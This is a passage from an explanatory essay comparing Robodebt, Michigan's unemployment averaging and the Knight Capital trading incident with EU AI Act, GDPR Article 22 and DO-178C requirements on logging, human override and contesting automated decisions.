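Both systems made the same mistake thousands of times, like the language models that gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs of an experiment. Did this consistency make the mistakes easier to correct?

This helped in Australia mainly because the government could tell how it had calculated each debt. The court declared a debt invalid if it rested on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person had earned a steady income. That one test applied to hundreds of thousands of decisions. Officials could then sort people by whether averaging had produced their debt, whether they had paid anything, and whether payslips had later replaced the average. The settlement required the accounting firm KPMG to check the sorting.

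Even so, the judge described a huge and costly programme to identify the debts, and both sides realised only around June 2020, months into the case, that the claimants fell into several groups. A uniform error makes the affected debts easier to find only if the records contain the detail that defines the error.

Replaying the logs or re-executing the calculation would have reproduced each wrong debt exactly, because neither adds the missing fortnightly earnings. The government therefore cancelled every debt based on averaging, without first working out what each person really owed. In Michigan, the agency reviewed its old cases and tallied why it had reversed them. Averaging was the main cause of reversal among the staff-assisted cases, but the agency still had to go through thousands of files.

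Anyone who knows a fixed rule can check it, an advantage that neither government used well. Checking the $2,600 example above takes a few lines of arithmetic. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt as "extremely rigid" and its recommendation that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. If an agency published a language model's instructions, those experts would learn much less about how the model will decide a particular case.

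### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the cause back several years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter told it to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares.
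2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old flag, a marker in an order that switches a function on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On August 1, customers' orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing told it to stop.

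Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and eventually lost over $460 million.

While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff tried to roll back by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders still carried the flag and now started Power Peg on those servers too.

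The old code was harmless only while it received no flagged orders. To return to a safe state, Knight would also have had to block those orders or disconnect the servers from the market. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. An insurer that restores last month's model but keeps this month's prompts and tools faces a milder version of this risk, because that combination may be untested.

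Knight then tried to reverse the trades. The TRADE's *Prevention better than the cure for US equity markets* reports that only six of about 148 affected stocks qualified. Under the rules, the exchange could cancel a trade only if its price was far enough from a reference price, for example at least 10% away for a stock costing $25 or less. Even in those six stocks, it cancelled only trades beyond a cut-off price. For the stock KWK, it cancelled trades at $5.91 or more, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. None of these sources gives the share of the 4 million trades that the exchange cancelled.

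Knight asked the SEC for an exemption but didn't get one (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). Its chief executive, Tom Joyce, argued that a firm should be able to fix an error (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches*, 2012). The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, saw no good reason to spread the losses from Knight's mistakes across the market (Financial Planning, *Schapiro*).

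Schapiro had the better argument. Each of Knight's mistaken purchases had a seller who may have placed an ordinary order and already spent the proceeds. Cancelling the trades would have corrected Knight's mistake by disrupting the sellers' legitimate business, much as restoring a whole file erases a colleague's later edit. It would also have given trading firms less reason to check their software. A group of other firms rescued Knight, whose shareholders lost 70% of their stake.

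Knight paid $12 million to settle SEC charges that it violated the market access rule, which requires a firm to have controls that stop erroneous or duplicate orders before they reach the market (SEC, 2013). The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. Knight had also received 97 automated emails mentioning an error with Power Peg before the market opened, but it hadn't set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

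### What the law requires

Several European rules address whether people can trace, override or contest an automated decision. Aviation regulators have required predictable software for decades. The table compares these requirements with the rule that Knight broke.

| Rule | Bitwise determinism | Record | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | No | Automatic logs | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | A person must be able to override or reverse an output |
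| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No, but consistent performance | Stated accuracy levels | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | None specified | Human review and a right to contest |
| US market access rule | No | Written controls and procedures | No, it requires prevention |
| DO-178C, for aircraft software | Not in those words, but predictable behaviour on the aircraft's own computer | Detailed evidence from requirements to tests | No, it aims at prevention |

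### The EU AI Act

Articles 12, 14 and 15 cover AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but they don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that an amending law published in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment and education, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new timetable covers the part of the Act containing these three articles.

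Cooley also lists August 2, 2030 for systems that public authorities use. The original Act set that date for systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply, so an authority that introduces a new system in 2028 probably can't wait until then to comply.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. It doesn't require a record of every model answer and tool result, which log replay needs. The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. In the Robodebt case, claimants filed their class action more than four years after the first debts, so an agency that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the logs of those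 debts long before.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. Reversing an output doesn't guarantee that anyone can undo its consequences. Overseers also may not use this power if they trust the machine too much, so the Act requires that they be made aware of that tendency. The same tendency may have led Anthropic's testers to approve most of the dangerous commands they saw.

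Article 15 requires appropriate and consistent levels of accuracy, robustness and security. This applies more to the system as a whole than to any single case. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 5% of applicants every month, but would wrongly reject a different 5% if rerun. It could arguably comply because its accuracy is steady, even though the same applicant could get a different decision on a rerun. Technical standards should make the requirement more precise, and their late arrival was the main reason for the delay.

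The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, even if it had run in Europe. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether to grant or reclaim public benefits, but its introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, as Robodebt did. The list also does not cover the insurer's household claims, because its entry on insurance concerns assessing risk and setting prices for life and health policies.

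### The right to contest a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, regardless of how the software works. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it.

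In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. If the burst-pipe claim arose in Europe and the agent decided it alone, the policyholder could probably demand that a person look at it.

Legal protection depends largely on whether a decision was "solely" automated. An insurer might have an employee click "approve" on each denial and then argue that a human made the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited one such argument by holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides.

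Article 22 of the GDPR requires a remedy but leaves the organisation to work out what records it needs to provide one. A reviewer can't do much without knowing which documents the agent read. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved, and in 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of how the organisation used their data. Rerunning the decision exactly would not give them that explanation.

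A right like this works only if the person affected uses it, and it deals with one decision at a time. Robodebt's 29 tribunal defeats show how an organisation can lose individual cases and continue the same practice.

### Aviation software

Aviation takes a different approach, because nobody can contest a crash or adequately compensate for it. DO-178C, the main standard US and European regulators use to assess aircraft software, sets stricter objectives for software whose failure would have worse effects. For the most critical software, developers must link every requirement to the code that fulfils it and to tests of that code. They must also show that the tests exercise the code thoroughly, including each condition that can change a decision.

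The standard requires developers to show that the software produces the required results, within the required time and memory, on the computer that will fly. It has no general rule that every bit must match. In practice, the standard favours programs that always behave the same way, since testing reveals little about a program that may act differently next time. A change of hardware means verifying the software again, which also avoids the problem of different types of GPU giving different answers.

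Regulators also worry that programs sharing a multicore chip can slow each other down by competing for memory. US and European guidance requires developers to find and limit this interference. As with batch invariance, the aim is to keep other work from affecting the result, but here the main danger is that a correct answer comes too late.

Learned components fit this system badly. A programmer can point to the line of code that lowers the landing gear and to the requirement behind it, but nobody can say what one of a neural network's millions of weights does or which requirement it serves. Developers can make the network deterministic by fixing the weights, the chip and the order of addition. It is harder to show that its outputs are right in conditions the training data didn't cover.

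Regulators have therefore started with networks that stop learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates these from systems that keep learning in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance from the same year excludes learning in operation. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate and show that their data cover those conditions. It also asks them to test for consistency, as distinct from determinism, by checking whether small changes in the input cause large changes in the output.
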